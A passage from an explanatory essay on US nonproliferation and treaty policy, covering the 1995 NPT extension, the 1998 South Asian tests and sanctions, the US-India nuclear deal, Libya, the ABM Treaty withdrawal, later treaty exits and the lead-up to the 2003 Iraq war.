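South Africa had influence because it had built a few nuclear weapons, destroyed them and joined the treaty in 1991. Jean du Preez, one of its delegates, described in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) how the country reached its position. At a meeting in early April, the foreign minister preferred a limited extension, but Thabo Mbeki, the deputy president, overruled him, arguing that the treaty was too important to risk. Mbeki proposed supporting indefinite extension together with a set of principles by which members could judge the nuclear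 powers, and du Preez and a colleague drafted them overnight. Du Preez found no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind, although the two letters had prompted the meeting. A Canadian diplomat remembers working out the principles earlier with the same colleague at an English country house, but the idea did not come from Washington in either account.

With Mandela's government in favour of indefinite extension, the Non-Aligned Movement could not agree on a common position against it. On 5 May Canada presented a resolution with 104 signatures, more than the roughly 90 votes needed. Du Preez doubts that all the signatories would have voted for it in public, since two advocacy groups had counted only 63 to 73 clear supporters from the delegates' speeches. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan president of the conference, avoided a vote, and on 11 May the members adopted a text stating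 that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension.

Dhanapala's wish to avoid a vote gave Egypt leverage, because it could threaten to call one. Egypt wanted action on Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. The United States would not accept a resolution that named Israel, and bypassed Egypt's diplomats to appeal to President Hosni Mubarak. The United States, Russia and Britain then sponsored a milder resolution that called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states maintain that they accepted indefinite extension because of this resolution, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The diplomats at the reunion thought the extension would have passed without it.

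American power and concessions both helped make the treaty permanent in 1995. Washington was even ready to offer a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against members that had none, but never had to. The nuclear powers made sure, however, that the extension did not depend on their promises. They had the three main decisions listed on separate lines so that nobody could read one as a condition of another. Once the treaty was permanent, the other members could no longer refuse to renew it if the nuclear powers broke their word.

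### What became of the promises

In the principles, reprinted in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, the members called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time and all five nuclear powers stopped test explosions, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never taken effect. The members also wanted an early ban on producing material for bombs, but no such ban exists. The United States and Russia dismantled thousands of weapons, but the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

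Members review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed statement, the third failure in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argued that such conferences should not concentrate on regional disputes, which had also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022.

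Du Preez thinks a renewable treaty might have done worse than the permanent one. With a 25-year term, members would have had to agree on another term at the 2022 review conference, where they could not even agree on a closing statement. The states without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage when they accepted permanent extension in 1995, but the treaty might have lapsed if they had not.

### The tests of May 1998

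India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. It regarded the treaty as discriminatory and refused to sign the test ban in 1996. In late 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations for a test, and Clinton's ambassador persuaded the Indian government to stop. A Hindu nationalist government took office in March 1998 and hid its preparations better. India announced three explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to Clinton that he was worried about China, which had helped Pakistan become a nuclear power.

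Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid and aircraft if Pakistan did not test. Sharif was under intense pressure at home to match India. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

The diplomats whom Onderco and Nuti brought together attributed the tests mainly to domestic nationalism and saw little connection to the 1995 extension. But the permanent treaty and the test ban were at least reasons to test soon. The treaty left India with no prospect of joining as a recognised nuclear power, and the ban threatened to bring more serious consequences for later tests.

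On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests but imposed no penalties. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them, and urged them to join the treaty without the status of nuclear powers.

American law did. Under an act of 1994, the president had to punish any state outside the five that tested a nuclear device:

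- The United States would end most aid, all arms sales and all government credit.
- It would oppose loans from the World Bank and similar lenders.
- American banks could not lend to the government concerned, except to buy food.
- American companies could not export certain technology with military uses.

Congress had given the president no power to waive these penalties, so that a country seeking nuclear weapons would not expect to avoid them through negotiation.

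### How the sanctions came off

American farmers were the first to get relief from the sanctions. Pakistan bought a lot of wheat from the American Northwest using government credit, which the sanctions had cut off. In July Congress exempted food exports, and Clinton signed the bill in time for American growers to compete for a large Pakistani order. In October Congress let him waive most of the other penalties for a year, and in 1999 it made that power permanent. Clinton used it to resume some lending and to let Pakistan, which was close to default, receive an international loan.

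Clinton's officials asked India and Pakistan to sign the test ban treaty, stop making bomb material, limit their missiles and tighten export controls. Both countries stopped testing, but neither signed the treaty or stopped making the material. George W. Bush already wanted better relations with India, and after the September 11 attacks he needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan, so on 22 September 2001 he waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries.

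### An exception for India

In July 2005 Bush went further and offered India civilian nuclear trade. He wanted a strong partner in Asia, partly to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection but kept the other eight available for military use. It also promised to continue its pause in testing.

The offer conflicted with rules that Washington had created because of India. After the 1974 test, the United States brought together the main exporters of nuclear technology in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* recounts that a 1978 American law then ended nuclear cooperation with India because India would not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites. In 1992 the suppliers also made such inspections a condition of supply, and in 1995 the treaty's members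 wrote the condition into their principles as a "necessary precondition" for new supplies. The Acronym Institute saw the 1995 provision at the time as a way to put pressure on Israel, India and Pakistan.

Congress changed American law in 2006 to allow civil nuclear trade with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, also had to grant an exemption, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted. They gave way in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying, and Congress approved the agreement with India the next month.

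Supporters of the US-India nuclear agreement argued that some inspection was better than none and that India had not spread its technology to others. Critics answered that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for a similar agreement and did not get one. From 2009 it blocked talks on banning bomb material, citing India's advantage. China sold Pakistan more reactors despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Fifteen years after the US-India agreement, American companies had not built a reactor in India.

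### Libya

Libya joined the treaty in 1975 and later broke it by secretly buying centrifuges and a bomb design from a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted to escape sanctions imposed mainly over terrorism. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, his officials offered to talk to Britain. That October, American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Gaddafi announced that he would give up his weapons programmes, and American aircraft soon flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

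In February 2011 Libyans rebelled, and Gaddafi's forces advanced on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO kept bombing until the rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, whom they killed in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had concluded in March that the 2003 agreement was a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. In 2018 John Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, held up Libya as a model for North Korea, whose government reacted furiously.

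Libya was still years from a bomb in 2003, with many of its centrifuges in crates, and NATO attacked in 2011 for reasons other than the programme. Gaddafi's fate nevertheless gave other governments good reason to doubt that a promise of better relations would survive a change of circumstances. He had received only informal assurances about his security, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller noted in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). North Korea had tested a weapon five years before Gaddafi fell, so his fate cannot explain why it built one.

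### Rules or interests?

The table compares American policy towards seven states.

| State | Treaty and nuclear status | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined; undeclared weapons since the late 1960s | Tried to stop the programme, then tolerated it and gave large amounts of aid |
| India | Never joined; tested in 1974 and 1998 | Ended nuclear trade, imposed sanctions in 1998, lifted them by 2001, resumed nuclear trade in 2008 |
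| Pakistan | Never joined; tested in 1998 | Cut aid in 1979 and 1990, restored it after 1981 and 2001 |
| Iraq | Member; secret programme dismantled after 1991 | Kept the embargo, then invaded in 2003 |
| Libya | Member; gave up its programme in 2003 | Lifted sanctions, then joined the war of 2011 |
| Iran | Member; hid enrichment work until 2002 | Imposed sanctions, eased them under a 2015 agreement, restored them in 2018, later bombed nuclear sites |
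| North Korea | Member until 2003; tested from 2006 | Paid for a freeze until 2002, then imposed sanctions |

The three states that never joined the treaty got the best treatment. This is legally defensible, because they had broken no promise under the treaty, whereas the other four had. But that does not explain why the United States wrote a rule and then exempted India from it.

Pakistan is the clearest evidence that American interests decided how strictly Washington enforced the rules. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work, but wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, then defence secretary, as saying of the nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Aid stopped again in 1990, after the Soviet army had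 left, and resumed in 2001, when the United States was about to fight in Afghanistan. The programme was more advanced each time. By 2001 Khan had also supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea, yet Pakistan became one of the largest recipients of American military aid, as The New York Review of Books pointed out.

Still, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) found in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* that Washington tried to stop even its friends Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb, and pressed them not to test when that failed. It also forced South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. American governments opposed new nuclear states fairly consistently, but they would not sacrifice a more urgent goal to stop one.

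### Miller's hidden successes

The sanctions of 1998 look like a clear failure, and similar sanctions have rarely worked. Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear weapons programme already under way, and they succeeded in three.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that this count leaves out the states that never start a weapons program. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible with a series of laws in the late 1970s. Since then, governments that depend on American trade, aid or protection have known they risk losing it if they seek a bomb, and have usually not tried. Those that go ahead either depend little on the United States or want the bomb badly enough to accept the losses, so sanctions rarely change their minds.

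Suppose twenty states want nuclear weapons. Fifteen give up the idea because they fear sanctions. The other five start programmes, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in five, but sanctions and the fear of them have stopped sixteen of the twenty states.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that those most dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the sanctions laws passed. By his count, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the following decades. His argument also explains why imposed sanctions worked on South Korea and Taiwan, which had started their programmes before the laws existed and had not expected such heavy penalties.

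Other changes in the same years weaken this argument. In a set of reviews of Miller's later book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the treaty took effect in 1970, only a few years before the American laws, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. Julia Macdonald made the same point about the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Sanctions may still have had a large effect, but these overlaps prevent a precise estimate of it.

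India and Pakistan fit Miller's theory well, since both had pursued the bomb for decades and were determined to keep it. But Washington forgave them quickly, which could weaken its threat against the next state if that state thinks it is important enough to be forgiven too. In 2019 Miller was more worried about Washington punishing states that comply, because a threat works only if a state can avoid punishment by complying. He argued that Washington had punished Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran even after they limited their programmes.

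### An aim older than primacy

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been a main aim of American policy since 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up world trade. The tools he lists include the treaty, sanctions, alliances and preventive attacks. In his view, the United States wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action, which any new nuclear state could limit. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, Gavin (2019) writes that research on these efforts has undermined the usual view of the treaty as a grand bargain.

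If Gavin is right, unipolarity did not create the policy, though it may have made exceptions easier. Andrew Coe, another of Miller's reviewers, argues that during the Cold War neither superpower could let its friends have the bomb without the other doing the same, so both enforced a general ban. By 2008, when Washington made an exception for India, it had no such rival to fear, although China responded in a similar way on a smaller scale by selling reactors to Pakistan.

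Gavin's theory does not easily explain that exception, because Bush mainly wanted India as a partner and gave up a rule that the United States had spent thirty years persuading others to adopt. Gavin can still describe the agreement as an attempt to limit the damage after prevention had failed, since India accepted more inspections and kept its pause in testing.

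## Treaties and institutions the United States left or refused

The United States changed a rule for India that it had written for everyone else. In other cases it helped write a treaty and then did not join it, or withdrew from one it had already joined.

An American president can sign a treaty alone, but ratifying it, which makes it binding, requires the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. A government can refuse or leave an agreement by signing and never ratifying it, withdrawing its signature, using the treaty's exit clause, or ceasing to do what it promised. The first three are normally lawful, though people often describe all four as breaking a treaty.

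### Signing without ratifying: the test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms wanted to vote on. In 1999 Democrats threatened to hold up Senate business unless they got a vote on the treaty. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, already had enough votes to defeat it, so he agreed to a vote within two weeks (Arms Control Association, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*).

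The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small Russian tests, or keep its own ageing weapons reliable forever without testing them. Sixty-two senators said they preferred to postpone the vote, but rescheduling it required the consent of all 100, and a few conservatives refused. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 to 51, leaving the treaty 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed. *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999) reports that the Senate had not rejected an arms control agreement before in the nuclear age.

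Clinton said the United States would continue the pause in nuclear testing that it had begun in 1992. It did so, although it had no legal duty to.

### Withdrawing a signature: the International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute of 1998 created a permanent court to try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Clinton signed it on 31 December 2000, the last possible day, but advised his successor not to send it to the Senate in its existing form. The court can try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed in member countries. That worried American officials because the United States had troops in dozens of countries.

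A state that has signed a treaty is supposed to avoid undermining its purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. George W. Bush's administration gave this notice for the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, on 6 May 2002. In a short letter to the UN secretary general, *International Criminal Court* (2002), John Bolton wrote that the United States did not intend to join and had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". UN News' *US says it will not become party to Rome Statute* (2002) reports that the UN circulated the notice to the other governments in the normal way.

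The Bush administration had said that it would do nothing to undermine the International Criminal Court, the Congressional Research Service (2002) noted. But in August 2002 Bush signed a law that restricted cooperation with the court and authorised him to use force to free Americans in its custody. American officials then asked other governments to promise never to hand Americans over to it. Their "ultimate goal", according to a statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, was an agreement with every country in the world, and more than a hundred signed. Few states could have attempted this, but American opposition had not stopped the court from opening in July 2002, with most of America's European allies as members.

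### Using an exit clause: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two areas against long-range missiles, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Neither side could defend its whole territory, put interceptors at sea, in the air or in space, or give them to allies. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut down its defenses there in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

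Both governments hoped that limiting missile defences would remove a reason to build more missiles. The negotiators reasoned that each side stayed safe because it could retaliate. Suppose a country would have 200 warheads left after a surprise attack. If the attacker has no defence, all 200 can reach it, so it has good reason not to attack. If its interceptors can stop 150, only 50 get through. The other country will then want at least 150 more warheads, or will be tempted to fire early in a crisis before it loses any.

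The number of Soviet long-range warheads still roughly quadrupled between 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed, and the late 1980s, mostly because each missile could now carry several. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that favours missile defence, argues that the treaty made this easier by sparing Moscow an expensive competition in a field where the Americans were ahead. The treaty may have saved Moscow money, but that doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have built fewer warheads if it had faced American interceptors. The large cuts agreed in 1991 also came while the treaty was in force.

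Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In his remarks and the formal note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the administration said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was no longer an enemy. It argued that the danger now came from terrorists and hostile states that might acquire long-range missiles, and that the treaty prevented the United States from developing a defence against them. The exit clause required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had put the country's supreme interests at risk. The administration cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

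North Korea's 1998 launch over Japan gave this argument some force. Bush also mentioned the September 11 attacks, but they did not strengthen it, since the hijackers had used airliners. A study group at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already recommended overturning the treaty in 1995, as its members recalled in the foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*.

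Changing the treaty was an alternative to leaving it. Putin said Russia had been ready to modify it, but the Americans only wanted to discuss leaving it together. According to the Arms Control Association, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said the United States had made several proposals, but admitted that it had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis for joint withdrawal.

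### Russia's two answers

Earlier in 2001, Russian officials had warned that an American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could bring down more than 30 other agreements. Putin's statement on the day of the announcement was much milder. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he called the decision "a mistake" but said "with full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already penetrate missile defences. He also proposed cutting each side's long-range arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. Bush had offered 1,700 to 2,200, and in May 2002 the two signed a short treaty that used Bush's numbers.

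Russia retaliated once. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force. START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the cheapest way to overwhelm a missile defence.

By 2014 Putin was describing the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as a danger to the whole world, according to TASS's *US withdrawal from ABM Treaty created threat of disrupting balance of forces*. In March 2018 he presented a set of new weapons as Russia's response to the withdrawal. He said that unless Russia acted, the Americans might eventually be able to intercept all its missiles. "Nobody wanted to listen to us," he said. "So listen now." RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* gives the text with commentary.

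| Weapon | How Putin said it would defeat defences | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile | Can attack over the South Pole, with many warheads | Reportedly failed four of five tests; may be entering service |
| Avangard, a glider launched by a missile | Manoeuvres at over 20 times the speed of sound | Readiness unverified |
| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | Too fast to intercept | Used in Ukraine, which says it has shot some down |
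| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low with almost unlimited range | At least 13 tests since 2016; apparently its first long flight in October 2025 |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels under water | Tested in October 2025; readiness unverified |

The last column follows Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, who also counts the Zircon, a naval missile.

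The American defence was far too small to do what Putin feared in 2018. The United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and Russia was allowed 1,550 deployed warheads. Even if every interceptor had destroyed a warhead, they would have stopped less than three percent of that force. Russian planners had a stronger case for worrying about future defences, because nothing capped them after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. They had to prepare for whatever the United States might build over the next thirty years, and for the possibility that its defence would face only the warheads that survived an American first strike.

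Still, the withdrawal doesn't explain the whole list. Russia needed the Sarmat to replace an ageing Soviet missile, and the Kinzhal, with a range of about 2,000 kilometres, is mainly a weapon for wars near Russia. Putin said that Russia had tested an early version of the glider in 2004, so work on it had probably begun before Bush left the treaty. The American exit gave Russia a public justification for these programmes and probably made some of them, especially Burevestnik and Poseidon, easier to fund. Bush was right that Russia would accept his decision in 2001, but Russia could not yet afford much of a response.

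### Ceasing to comply: the Iran agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection. In return, the other countries lifted sanctions. President Obama never sent the agreement to the Senate, where it would have failed. His administration described it as a set of political commitments, so it had no exit clause like the one Bush had used.

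On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear agreement and restore sanctions. He objected that some of its limits on Iran's nuclear program would expire after ten to fifteen years and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Lawyers disagree about whether the withdrawal broke international law, because a Security Council resolution had endorsed the agreement.

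Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in bombs. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions through a procedure reserved for participants in the agreement. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected the attempt, mostly because the United States had announced two years earlier that it was no longer a participant.

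### Other refusals and exits

| Agreement or body | What the United States did | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | Signed in November 1998; Bush rejected it in March 2001 | Harm to the economy; no limits for China and India |
| Iran nuclear agreement | Stopped taking part in May 2018 | Expiring limits; missiles not covered |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Gave notice in February 2019; left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
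| Open Skies Treaty, on unarmed observation flights | Gave notice in May 2020; left in November 2020 | Russia had restricted flights |
| Paris climate agreement | Left in November 2020; rejoined in February 2021; left again in January 2026 | Unfair economic burden |
| World Health Organization | Gave notice in July 2020; cancelled it in January 2021; left in January 2026 | Handling of Covid-19; size of American payments |

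The American complaint that Russia had a missile banned by the INF Treaty was well founded, and NATO supported it. American officials also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many such missiles. Putin replied in February 2019 that if the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe, Russia would aim weapons at the "decision-making centers" behind them, according to MEMRI's *Putin's address to Russia's Federation Council*.

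In October 2026 he was still saying that the United States, not Russia, had left the arms control agreements (RIA Novosti, 2026). His account omits that Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty on long-range weapons, in February 2023 and cancelled its ratification of the test ban that November.

### What Trump left in 2025 and 2026

Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris agreement and the World Health Organization for the second time on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Two weeks later he signed Executive Order 14199, which ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty the country belonged to, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Presidential memoranda withdraws the US from international organizations*. In July his administration announced that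 the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026.

The review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), in which Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. Many are small, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Some are offices or expert panels without member states, and for UN bodies "withdrawal" only means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The list also includes the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which the United States helped set up in the 1990s to find civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists.

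The most important treaty on the list is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The United States joined it in 1992 under George H. W. Bush, and the Paris agreement operates under it, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Announces U.S. Withdrawal from International Climate Treaty*. A country can leave the convention a year after giving formal notice. President Biden rejoined the Paris agreement with a letter, but only members of the convention can belong to that agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

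### Does unipolarity explain the pattern?

The lack of a rival was probably not the main cause of these decisions, because the United States refused a number of agreements before 1991 and did not refuse fewer as China caught up. The Senate kept the country out of the League of Nations in 1919 and 1920 and took 37 years to approve the Genocide Convention. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan rejected the UN treaty on the law of the sea, left UNESCO and withdrew from the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice after Nicaragua sued the United States there. Most of the withdrawals in the table date from after 2017, when the American lead was already shrinking.

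The Senate's two-thirds rule explains some refusals. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, and the treaty still failed. But the test ban treaty did not get even a simple majority, so the rule does not explain that defeat.

The rule also affects how long commitments last, because presidents who can't find 67 votes make agreements without the Senate, and their successors can drop these easily. The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for 30 years and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles for 31, but kept to the Iran agreement for less than three. Senate approval doesn't protect a treaty completely, because presidents have left several without asking the Senate again. Republican presidents made all the withdrawals described here, and Biden, a Democrat, reversed two of Trump's.

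In the same years the United States accepted some demanding obligations. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, although Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on security grounds. The country joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) through an ordinary law, and in 2003 Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, and its exporters wanted access to foreign markets, so both agreements required more change from others than from Americans. Even so, the United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

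Of all the American withdrawals and refusals, the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the one that unipolarity explains best. Reagan wanted a missile shield as much as George W. Bush did, but he faced a Soviet Union that could add warheads quickly, and he stayed in the treaty. Russia could no longer do this when Bush withdrew. American primacy made it possible for Bush to leave, but he left because of a long-standing belief in missile defence.

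### Krauthammer against Ikenberry

In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) defended these refusals as part of what he called "the new unilateralism". He wanted the United States to act with partners if it could find them, but to decide its aims first and give no partner a veto. He thought many treaties were an attempt by weaker states, and by American liberals, to tie down the United States like Gulliver. He asked rhetorically whether the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was going to restrain North Korea. He made an exception for the World Trade Organization because he thought free trade was plainly worth some loss of sovereignty.

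Some realists accepted Krauthammer's aims but worried that acting alone would cause resentment and deprive the United States of help it would need later. Krauthammer replied that goodwill gained the country very little. He argued that al-Qaeda had planned the September 11 attacks while Clinton was consulting other governments. He also said that Yemen had obstructed the American investigation of the 2000 bombing of the destroyer *Cole*, then began to cooperate after it saw what happened in Afghanistan. He added that accepting a bad treaty to please others would only strengthen the idea that American actions need their approval.

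That autumn, Ikenberry's essay *America's Imperial Ambition* drew on his idea of strategic restraint to answer the same way of thinking. He argued that other states would gradually stop accepting a government's lead if it demanded that they follow rules while keeping its own freedom of action. They would not need to form a military alliance against it, because they could simply help it less.

Krauthammer was right about the short term. Russia accepted the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, more than a hundred governments promised not to send Americans to the International Criminal Court, and no state left an alliance with the United States over Kyoto. But his best example of determination producing a coalition is weaker than he thought. He wrote that Arab governments joined the Gulf War because George H. W. Bush was clearly ready to act alone, though he also quoted Scowcroft's view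 that they would have deserted if Bush had gone on to Baghdad, so their support depended on a limit Bush had accepted.

The evidence for Ikenberry's prediction took longer to appear. Other countries set up the International Criminal Court and brought the Kyoto Protocol into force without the United States, which then had less say in how they worked. In 2020 Britain and France, which shared many of Trump's worries about Iran, would not help him restore UN sanctions. Ikenberry had predicted losses of this kind, but they were modest, and some came from disagreement with Trump's Iran policy rather than from the way he had left the nuclear agreement.

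## The 2003 invasion of Iraq

In 2002, while Krauthammer and Ikenberry argued about whether the United States should accept limits from others, George W. Bush was preparing to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 without the Security Council's approval. Bush said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Scholars still disagree about whether weapons were the main reason for the war.

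The invasion was a preventive war, begun to stop Iraq from becoming a threat later. Bush's officials called the policy pre-emption, although Iraq was not about to attack anyone.

### From September 2001 to Resolution 1441

On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, an aide noted that Rumsfeld wanted to know whether the evidence was "good enough" to hit Saddam as well as bin Laden. The next day Bush pressed his counterterrorism director, Richard Clarke, to look for an Iraqi role, although Clarke told him that al-Qaeda was responsible. In November, as the Taliban lost Kabul, Bush asked Rumsfeld for a new war plan for Iraq. *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* collects these and many other records (Butt 2019).

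American intelligence agencies did not rank Iraq among their five most pressing concerns in early 2002. That July the head of British intelligence told Prime Minister Tony Blair that Washington now considered war inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, persuaded Bush to go to the United Nations first. He warned Bush that the UN might solve the problem, in which case there would be no war.

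Bush addressed the UN on 12 September 2002, and in October Congress authorised him to use force. Members of Congress had demanded a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, which the administration had not requested. The agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of the best-known evidence was weak:

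- Iraq had tried to buy 60,000 aluminium tubes. The administration said they were for centrifuges, but experts at the Energy and State departments thought they were for rockets.
- An Iraqi defector codenamed "Curveball" described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence officers, who handled him, had warned that he was unreliable.
- Bush said in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Butt traces the claim to forged documents about Niger.

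Butt believes that the administration lied. The political scientist Robert Jervis disagreed, and thought that no responsible analyst could have concluded at the time that Iraq's programmes had ended. Jervis's defence is stronger for chemical and biological weapons, which even many opponents of the war thought Iraq still had. The nuclear evidence was much weaker, and officials made it sound far more certain than their own experts did.

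The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach" of its earlier obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to disarm. Iraq had to declare all its weapons programmes within 30 days and let inspectors go anywhere. The Council warned of "serious consequences" if Iraq failed to comply, but did not expressly authorise war. It planned to meet again if the inspectors reported obstruction. The United States and Britain later argued that Iraq's failure to comply had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use "all necessary means". Many international lawyers rejected this argument.

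### Four months of inspections

The inspectors returned on 27 November and made more than 700 visits to over 500 sites by mid-March. From January, Iraq gave them the access they wanted, even to presidential compounds. According to Butt, the inspectors begged for American and British intelligence but received only about three dozen locations, where they found no weapons.

On 7 March the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, had found missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, and Iraq was destroying them. But Iraq still could not account for some of its old chemical and biological stocks. Blix said he needed months, not years, to finish the remaining disarmament tasks.

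The United States and Britain gave up on a second UN resolution because France, Russia and others opposed it, and on 17 March Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. He was now demanding a change of government, so weapons inspectors could no longer certify that Iraq had complied.

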